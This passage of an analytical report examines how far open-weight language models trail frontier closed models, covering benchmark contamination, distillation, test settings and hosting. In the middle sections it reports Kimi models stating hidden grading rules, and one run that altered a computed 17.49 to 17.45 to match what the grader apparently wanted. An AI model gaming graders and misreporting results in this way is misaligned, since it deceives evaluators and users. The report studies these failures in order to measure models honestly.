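| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench | between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | about 3 to 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | CyberGym, Z.ai's own score | Mythos 5 | about 2 |

The results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 still can't be treated as points on one steady trend, because the leading models improved sharply in between. AISI called the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 some of the largest it had seen since it began testing. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

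After a jump like this, the measured lag depends more on the method used. An open model that matched Mythos Preview in November 2026 would be seven months behind it, but an analyst who compared the open model with the leaders' old trend line would report no lag, because it would be on that line.

The leading models jumped from 157 points on the Cyber ECI in March to 165 in early April. An open model could therefore climb from 158 to 164 without shortening its backward-looking lag.

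GLM-5.2 matched models released in February, so its four-month lag doesn't measure how long it takes to match the April models. AISI warns against using its result to predict whether or when open models will make the same jump.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting known flaws, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding new ones. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

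If that's right, open models may be much closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but no unsaturated public benchmark measures only the finding. Memorization also complicates such tests. Pogorelec reported that when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorized in training in about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it's unclear whether memorization makes the lag look shorter or raises all models' scores.

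## Do public benchmarks make followers look closer than they are?

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A model that has memorized a test's questions scores higher than its ability warrants, but this shortens the measured lag only if followers gain more from it than leaders do. The best evidence that they do is a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, which found that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Inflated public scores may not explain the whole difference, because the private benchmarks also cover other skills and testers run them differently.

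### How scores get too high

Contamination is the simplest cause. A benchmark's questions and answers spread across the web, and developers who collect web pages for training can pick them up without noticing. Developers can also train on new tasks that imitate a benchmark, and SemiAnalysis points out that companies can easily raise public scores by building practice environments that closely resemble the test. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may have a similar effect. If most of those answers concern benchmark-like problems, the trained model may gain more of the stronger model's test performance than of its general ability.

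| Cause | What the model trains on | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | the test's own questions, answers or hidden grading rules | the model reproduces test material that nobody gave it |
| Training to the test | new tasks that imitate the test | scores drop when testers alter the tasks or write fresh ones |
| Distillation | a stronger model's answers | scores are high in areas where the teacher answered freely and low where it refused |

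These signs can be misleading. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of small French-English models, including one version deliberately trained on benchmark questions. That version matched the leading scores for its size, but it also improved on some tests that weren't in its training data, by up to 17 points on the medical test CareQA. A good score on a fresh test therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on benchmark questions.

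Searching the training data for test questions would be more direct, but *Test of Time* (2025) notes that most developers of open-weight models keep that data private. Even full access might not be enough. The study used a model with public training data and tried to trace questions back to the 40 papers they came from. The right paper ranked first for 31 of 40 fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 7 of 40 questions written by a language model.

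### Four to six months, or eight to ten

The LessWrong study measured how long open models took to reach successive scores after closed models did on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The public ones included GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, and the private ones included FrontierMath and METR's time horizons. This produced about 110 lags, each dated by the open model that caught up. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and grew afterward.

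Few benchmarks had scores for every important model, so the authors had to decide which lags to trust. For each threshold, they asked whether the first closed and first open models recorded as reaching it would plausibly still have been first if the benchmark had scores for all the relevant models. They rejected the data point if a missing model would probably have changed the lag much. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgments, and the authors published its reasons. They overruled it several times, always to accept a point it had rejected.

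A language-model judge speeds up the work, but it still has to estimate how untested models would have scored. If it bases those estimates on public results, it may overrate untested open models and reject some long lags on private tests. That error would make the measured lag on private tests too short, so it can't explain the study's main finding.

The authors repeated the analysis with only Chinese open models. The results barely changed for the period since Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, but the lags before then were notably longer. So for the past two years, it has mattered little whether the follower is the best open model or the best Chinese open model.

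A more serious weakness is that 110 data points are only six or seven per benchmark over about three years, so a single missing test can affect the latest estimate. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI measured 46 percent, but under conditions that gave other models lower scores than their official ones. In the comments, one of the authors agreed that an official score in that range would add lags of about five months behind models from November 2025, and of eight or nine months at a lower threshold.

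### What else separates private tests from public ones

The private benchmarks tested different skills from the public ones. The lag was longest in reasoning, where all three benchmarks were private, so the results don't show whether open models did worse because the questions were secret or because they were about reasoning.

Public and private benchmarks also differ in who produces the scores. Six of the nine public benchmarks relied at least partly on results submitted by developers or other outsiders, while independent testers ran most of the private ones. To keep private questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the models' scores.

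Four of the eight private benchmarks may also have favored closed models. Two are versions of FrontierMath, and OpenAI had access to part of that test. The other two are ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions pass through closed developers' interfaces whenever someone tests their models. If a developer used such access, its model could cross a threshold too early, which would lengthen the measured lag. For example, a five-point boost on a test where closed models gain 2.5 points a month would add two months. The study acknowledges that this problem could make its estimate of the private lag too long.

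A fairer design would publish half of a test and withhold the other half, matching the two halves in skills and difficulty. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations this way. Their estimated abilities on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as inflated on the public half. But GIM was new, so developers had had little chance to train on its public questions. Repeating the comparison after the public questions have been online for a year or two would be more informative.

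Testing models on questions written after their release also rules out direct contamination. In November, *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested reasoning about videos in fog, snow and other poor conditions. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 85.4 percent, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol (87.8) and ahead of two other closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. So fresh questions don't always expose a large gap, at least in this one skill.

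*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) kept its annual reports, questions and answers off the public web before testing 20 models. It also compared models whose training data ended on different dates, to check further for leaks. The LessWrong study couldn't apply such a check uniformly to 17 benchmarks built by other people.

### V4 Pro's two software scores

CAISI ran both the public and the withheld tests itself, which removes many of the differences in test conditions. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by five points, 74 percent to 79. It trailed by 16 points on the withheld PortBench, 44 to 60, and by 17 points on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, 46 to 63. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro to do well on public tests.

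The closed models' scores suggest another explanation:

| Model | Weights | SWE-Bench Verified, public | PortBench, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 73% | 41% |

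GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed American model, scores almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, but trails it by 17 on PortBench. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tuned their models to SWE-Bench Verified too, or PortBench may separate strong and weak models more sharply or require different skills. Whatever the reason, the drop isn't unique to open-weight models.

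SWE-Bench Verified also contains flawed tasks that limit how far apart high scores can be. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 often failed them, and found that 82 (59.4 percent) had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84 percent, so Opus 4.6 had little room to pull ahead.

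Opus 4.6's odds of success are 1.3 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.9 times on PortBench. If the highest achievable score on SWE-Bench Verified were 84 percent, the first ratio would rise to 2.2, and the difference between the tests would disappear. The true limit must be higher, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored above 84 percent. But even a limit of 90 percent would raise the ratio to about 1.6, removing half of the difference.

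Public tests don't always hide V4 Pro's weaknesses, either. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the cyber test CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

### Test questions in the training data

Some open-weight developers have clearly trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with any answer options and the official answer, and none of that text had been in the prompt.

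Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions. In one case it even copied the misspelling "examble" from the original. It also reproduced 80 percent of GSM8K and 35 percent of GPQA's main set. The researchers then counted every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Score with leaked questions counted as wrong |
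|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh because it discounts leaked questions that a model might have solved anyway, but it also misses questions that a model memorized without reproducing them exactly.

The result is weaker evidence about the lag than those percentages suggest. Of the developers that have held the open-weight record since late 2024, only DeepSeek appears in the table, and its model lost just 1.5 points. Most of the 20 benchmarks are also too old and easy to separate today's best models.

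Another experiment tested how much deliberate contamination can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. It averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. On CAISI's scale, that difference would equal about 75 points, or six weeks of progress at the American frontier's recent pace. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.2 percent. The conversion to weeks is rough, but it suggests that even heavy contamination need not make a model look four months closer to the frontier.

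Closed models have memorized public tests too. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced official fixes or the wording of tasks. Claude quoted a comment from one fix word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark as a result. Its audit didn't include open-weight models, so it can't show whether open or closed models benefit more from memorization.

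### Hidden rules and imaginary graders

The evidence against Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more relevant to the current lag. The model leads Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it sometimes states grading rules from the test's hidden files. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. Benchleaking reports that when the model was asked to list its instructions, it included the four ranges that the hidden test checks.

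Vocal ranges appear in music textbooks, so that example alone proves little. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In an earlier investigation by R40 Research, the newer model kept following a hidden rule even after researchers changed the task to contradict it. If all nine tasks counted as failures, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score would fall by at most 14 points, and a drop that large could easily move it out of first place.

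The same researchers also tested models on altered versions of familiar tasks. The originals came from DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them and updates the tests to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 percent.

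Drops of 16 and 13 points are large, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The researchers tested no closed models, so their results don't show whether the leading ones would lose fewer points. If GPT-6 Astra also lost 15 points, the score gap would barely change.

In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, LatchBio, which publishes biology benchmarks, compared how often open and closed models mentioned in their written reasoning graders, reference solutions or the way a test was made. Such mentions appeared in about 61 percent of Kimi K3's runs, 28 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 10 to 14 percent of the GPT-5.6 models' and none of Grok 4.5's. In one run, Kimi K3 calculated 17.49 for the top result but reported 17.45, the value for the answer it predicted the test's author wanted.

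In a separate set of tasks, LatchBio removed every mention of grading from the instructions. Kimi K3 still referred to an evaluation in 29 percent of runs, compared with 26 percent when the instructions mentioned one. This suggests Moonshot's training rewarded the model for guessing what graders want. Other models may also guess this without writing it down, so the difference between companies may be smaller than it looks.

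On LatchBio's own tests, runs that mentioned an evaluation tended to score lower. Kimi K3 performed about as well on these tests as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. This five-month lag matches Kimi K3's lag on the ECI and is much longer than its lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. So for Kimi K3, the measured lag depends more on the choice of public index than on whether a test is familiar.

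Nathan Lambert, who builds open-weight models at the research institute Ai2, thinks public benchmarks do make followers look closer than they are. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he argued that leading American labs have a better sense of which abilities matter and that public benchmarks are easier to overfit. Many users had complained that Alibaba tuned Qwen 3.5 to benchmarks, though some of the model's odd behavior may have come from faults in Alibaba's service. Lambert put the lag at six to nine months.

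### How much comes from distillation?

Distillation can transfer real ability, in which case the follower has caught up. Distillation makes the lag look shorter than it is only if the follower does better on benchmarks than on other work.

The best-known figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic, an interested party. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* breaks down the company's February 2026 accusation that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

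Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Ai2's Olmo 3, and enough to improve a model. DeepSeek's share was probably too small to matter. But the amount each developer copied doesn't match how its models rank. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, yet other Chinese developers have set the open-weight records.

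Lambert wrote in February that distillation probably explained a large part of how open models keep up, but that it was becoming less important. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains why. Developers mostly use a stronger model's answers early on, to teach a model how to reason or to give it a start in a new field. They then rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from the results. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and this stage now accounts for more of the final performance. Distillation also doesn't always work best with the strongest model as the teacher.

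*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing it wouldn't seriously slow the developers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have their own data. None of these sources estimates the effect in months, and Interconnects doubts that anyone could easily do so.

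The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. But Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced that model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on cyberattacks. Anthropic blocks advanced cyberattack requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of those skills. Measured in months, however, Kimi K3 was no further behind in cyber skills than in general ability, so its poor cyberattack results are not a good sign of distillation.

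The leading models had improved unusually fast that April, which is another explanation for the large difference in cyber *scores*. GLM-5.3 also fits The Decoder's account poorly, because it came close in exploit tests to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that few outsiders could use.

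## How do test conditions and developers' own scores change the lag?

DeepSeek's own results make V4 Pro look about six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's do. CAISI read the scores in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, as putting the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's own tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Nearly all of the difference comes from which tests each side ran rather than how they ran them.

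Two tests appear in both DeepSeek's and CAISI's results. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reported 90.1 percent and CAISI got 90, so DeepSeek hadn't inflated that score. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek listed 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79. Opus 4.6's lead grew from 0.2 points to about five under CAISI's conditions. Some of that increase may be chance, because CAISI's score for V4 Pro has a standard error of 2.8 points.

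A large change in the SWE-Bench Verified score would barely move the overall lag, because the test carried only a tenth of the weight in CAISI's May rating. If CAISI had used DeepSeek's score instead of its own, V4 Pro's rating would have risen by roughly 10 points. At the American frontier's pace of 54 points a month, that would shorten the lag by about a week.

The choice of tests matters far more. Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro by 14 to 17 points on three tests missing from DeepSeek's report: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek can't have left out PortBench to hide a bad result, because CAISI keeps that test private. CAISI's presentation is selective too. Its chart of the disagreement shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside tests on which, according to the caption, V4 Pro lags. But its eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, including four tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus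 4.6.

DeepSeek claimed less for V4 Pro than CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores suggests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 tests for which DeepSeek's report gives results for both models. DeepSeek concluded that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about three to six months on reasoning. In DeepSeek's unpublished internal agent tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old, and approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old. These results imply a lag of five to seven months, which is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than to two months.

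### GLM-5.2 and the best reported score

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Both are newer than Opus 4.6, which was four months old when GLM-5.2 came out, so the claim implies a lag of less than four months. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6's 60 percent.

That gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't give a lag in months. Opus 4.8 scored only 61 percent on PortBench, so the test shows almost no progress between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A model could match Opus 4.8 on many other coding tasks and still score below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

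Z.ai's own scores only partly support its claim. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 in eight of the nine rows of coding results in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. The card has no column for Opus 4.7, so readers can't check whether GLM-5.2 beat it.

The one row that GLM-5.2 wins depends on the agent program. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 scores 81.0 percent and Opus 4.8 scores 85 percent when both use a program called Terminus-2. In a second row, labeled as the best reported agent program, GLM-5.2 leads by 82.7 to 78.9. But Opus 4.8 did better with Terminus-2, so if each model keeps its higher score, Opus 4.8 leads by 2.3 points.

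For the second row, Z.ai ran GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with no time limit and twice the program's usual output limit. Those settings are reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but they make a poor comparison unless the rival model is tested under the same conditions.

### Prompts, budgets and other settings

The choice of agent software can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching this software changes SWE-Bench Verified results by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that the effect is especially large for weaker models. Running every model on the same basic software therefore tends to lengthen the measured lag, while tuning the software only for the trailing model shortens it.

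Token budgets can work the same way. CAISI's weighted budget counts new input at 23 percent and all input, including text the model rereads at each step, at 2 percent. DeepSeek allowed V4 Pro up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context on software tasks. A run that used all 500 steps with an average of 50,000 tokens of context would use up CAISI's entire SWE-Bench budget through rereading alone. A tight budget lengthens the lag if the follower needs more steps than the leader, and shortens it if the leader would have made better use of the extra tokens.

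Reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model thinks before answering, matters most on hard problems. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro at three levels:

| Test | No reasoning | High | Maximum | Opus 4.6 at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex (mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% | 40.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 80.8% |

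On Apex and Terminal-Bench, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 when run at maximum effort but loses to it at high effort, one level below. Testing V4 Pro at high effort would therefore make its lag look longer. CAISI tested it at maximum effort but got 73.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, the same score DeepSeek reports with reasoning switched off. This shows how much the agent software and budget can lower a score.

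A prompt from Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics tests by 5 to 10 percent, though it asks only for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence level. Mathematics carried a quarter of the weight in July, so leaving the prompt out would have added very roughly a week to a month to the overall lag. DeepSeek also used a prompt for V4 Pro at maximum effort that asked it to prove each answer was correct. Its report doesn't mention giving rivals the same prompt.

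Prompts matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and sampling settings, and the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The test has only 198 questions, so a spread that small could be due to chance.

Compressing the weights can also lower a score. Hosts save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called *quantization*. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 750 at eight bits and 375 at four. CAISI tested the eight-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own customers. That version scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with Z.ai's own score of 91.2 percent, so compression didn't noticeably lower the score on that test.

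DeepSeek trained most of V4's weights to work at four bits, so four bits aren't necessarily too few. Compression lengthens the lag only when a host compresses a model enough to hurt its performance.

CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block requests, for its July capability tests, as in the joint test of Kimi K3. This probably has little effect on mathematics scores but can greatly affect cyber scores. Testing without safeguards makes sense for estimating when open models will reach the same underlying ability, but it overstates the lag for someone choosing between an open model and an ordinary Claude or GPT account.

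CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, including those that users of an open model can remove, which could also lengthen the lag. The effect was small in AISI's tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

### When the host is at fault

People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosts, because a developer that received the questions through its own service could train its next model on them. Epoch AI says developers' services often offer weaker data security than outside hosts. But an outside host may run the model badly.

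Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some had a lower output limit than they advertised. OpenRouter, an intermediary, didn't pass the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if errors continued after three retries. It usually fixes errors before publishing a score, so this test overstates how much they would lower a published score.

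Hosts had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with an established Qwen model. Early tests of an open model are therefore the most likely to understate its ability, and analysts use these same tests to calculate its lag at release.

According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then compared outside hosts with its own service and found widespread differences. It has since published tests that hosts can run to check their setup, which take about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot benefits when people blame hosts for low scores, but independent measurements support its complaint.

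Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, described an Artificial Analysis comparison in which gpt-oss-120b scored from 36.7 to 93.3 percent on the same mathematics competition, depending on the host.

Artificial Analysis (2026) turned such comparisons into an Endpoint Accuracy Index in August. An endpoint is the service through which a host offers a model. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's instructions, and expresses each endpoint's score as a percentage of that reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* gives the three tests equal weight:

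| Skill | Questions | Runs | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 500 | 3 | misread or badly formatted tool calls |
| Hard reasoning | 250 | 10 | answers cut short, reduced effort, compressed weights |
| Recall from long documents | 25 | 10 | documents cut short, empty answers |

An endpoint counts as matching the reference if their scores differ by no more than the 95 percent margin of error, which allows for chance variation in both sets of runs. The GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half the reference score or less on hard reasoning, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22 percent on tool calls, compared with 37 percent for the reference. Most V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it.

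The average can hide a serious fault. An endpoint that scores half as high as the reference on reasoning but matches it on the other two tests still gets 83 percent overall. The tests also favor harder questions, so everyday users may notice less of a difference. The long-document test has only 25 questions, and Artificial Analysis narrowed its margin of error in a November version.

The drop on tool calls from 37 to 22 percent equals about 127 points on CAISI's scale. If bad hosting caused a loss of that size on every test, it would add more than two months to the lag.

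CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro by running the weights itself. Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosts for GLM-5.2, and three of them label their versions as four-bit. A tester who picks a host by price or speed may therefore get a different version from the one CAISI ran.

Testers had fewer options with Kimi K3 because Moonshot offered it through its own service before publishing the weights. Artificial Analysis tested it the day after release, including on AA-Briefcase, its private test of long office projects. Testing through Moonshot's service avoided faulty outside hosts but exposed the private tasks to that service. That exposure can't have helped Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained, but it could help a later model. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

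### How much more could users get out of open models?

AISI thinks its untuned setup slightly underestimated open models, but it didn't measure by how much. Better tools can raise scores considerably, but they help closed models too, so the lag shrinks only if the trailing models gain more.

Developers' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, show both outcomes. The tools here include web search and, in DeepSeek's tests, a programming environment:

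| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 36.4% | 54.0% | 17.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 40.5% | 54.7% | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 37.7% | 48.2% | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |

With tools, Kimi K2.6 moves from behind Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead of it, but V4 Pro falls further behind. GLM-5.2 closes about two-thirds of its gap to Opus 4.8 when it uses tools. Z.ai's comparison isn't quite even, though, because GLM-5.2 answered only the text questions without tools, while the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cover the full set.

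Even the connection between a model and its agent program can affect its score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service test, with MiniMax's own interface than with the standard one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3 percent on SWE-Bench Verified from a similar change. Testing every model through the standard interface could therefore lower some models' scores substantially. Because the tests differ, these figures don't show that Chinese models always gain more.

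In a narrow field, users can build much more elaborate tools. DeepSeek combined V4 with a system that drafts mathematical proofs in ordinary language, discards weak ones and passes the rest to an agent that writes computer-checkable versions. Together, V4 and the system earned all 120 points on the 2025 Putnam competition. DeepSeek didn't report V4's score on the same problems without the system, so the system's contribution is unknown.

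Users can also fine-tune open models by training them further on their own examples. In the 2025 contamination experiment with a small Qwen model, the largest set of clean examples raised the average score by about 19 points. On CAISI's scale, that equals about two and a half months of frontier progress. The leading open models probably have less to gain, because their developers have already given them extensive training of this kind. DeepSeek, for instance, trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields before combining them into V4.

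Neither CAISI nor AISI fine-tuned the open models, so the lags they report apply to the models as released. A company with good data for one task might get much better results on that task by fine-tuning, but there is no sound basis for subtracting a fixed number of months from the overall lag.

### Whose scores go into the estimates?

Self-reported scores distort the lag most when an analyst compares them with someone else's results. DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, and CAISI measured 81 percent for GPT-5.5, which came out the same week. Comparing those two scores would suggest that V4 Pro had almost no lag, but when CAISI tested both models, V4 Pro trailed by seven points.

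Several published estimates combine scores from different kinds of testers:

| Estimate | Lag in months | Who produced the scores |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro on DeepSeek's benchmarks, as CAISI read them | 2 | DeepSeek's report |
| V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| V4 Pro on reasoning, by DeepSeek's account | 3 to 6 | DeepSeek's report |
| Epoch AI's average for January to May 2026 | 4 | mixed: Epoch AI, other testers and developers |
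| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | mixed: independent testers and developers |
| AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| V4 Pro on CAISI's suite | 8 | CAISI |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | mostly independent testers |

Mixing scores from different sources affects Epoch AI's estimate of the current lag less than the number of sources suggests, because the scores it takes from developers are mostly for older tests. Z.ai's model card also mixes sources. Outside organizations ran three of its coding tests, and GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 on all three. The gap was less than a point on one, but on another GLM-5.2 scored only half as high.

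Independent testing can produce about the same lag as a developer's own scores. Artificial Analysis tested V4 Pro itself, and its figure is almost the same as the one CAISI drew from DeepSeek's own benchmarks.

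## Which release dates should be compared?

The gap between two models with the same scores can be two months or six, depending on which dates an analyst compares. A developer finishes training a model, lets its own staff use it, gives it to selected outsiders and then opens it to the public. If the model is open-weight, the developer also publishes the weights. These steps can all happen on one day or take more than half a year. For GPT-4, SemiAnalysis counts 218 days, or 7.2 months, from the end of training to the release on 14 March 2023.

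Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release and 23.5 months after OpenAI finished training it. The longer figure overstates Meta's lag because it runs from the end of GPT-4's training to Llama's release, so it includes the time Meta took to release Llama after training it.

### From staff to partners to the public

Anthropic released its strongest models of early 2026 in stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Selected organizations got access for cyber defense on 7 April, but Anthropic decided against a general release.

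The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as equal to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Anthropic's ordinary customers therefore got this level of capability 105 days after its staff did.

The 9 June release still didn't give ordinary customers all of the model's skills. Filters detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. So 9 June is a reasonable public release date for most office work and programming, but not for cyberattack skills.

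Access was also brief at first. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored both models. The interruption affects estimates of what Anthropic's customers could use, but not of what the company could build by June.

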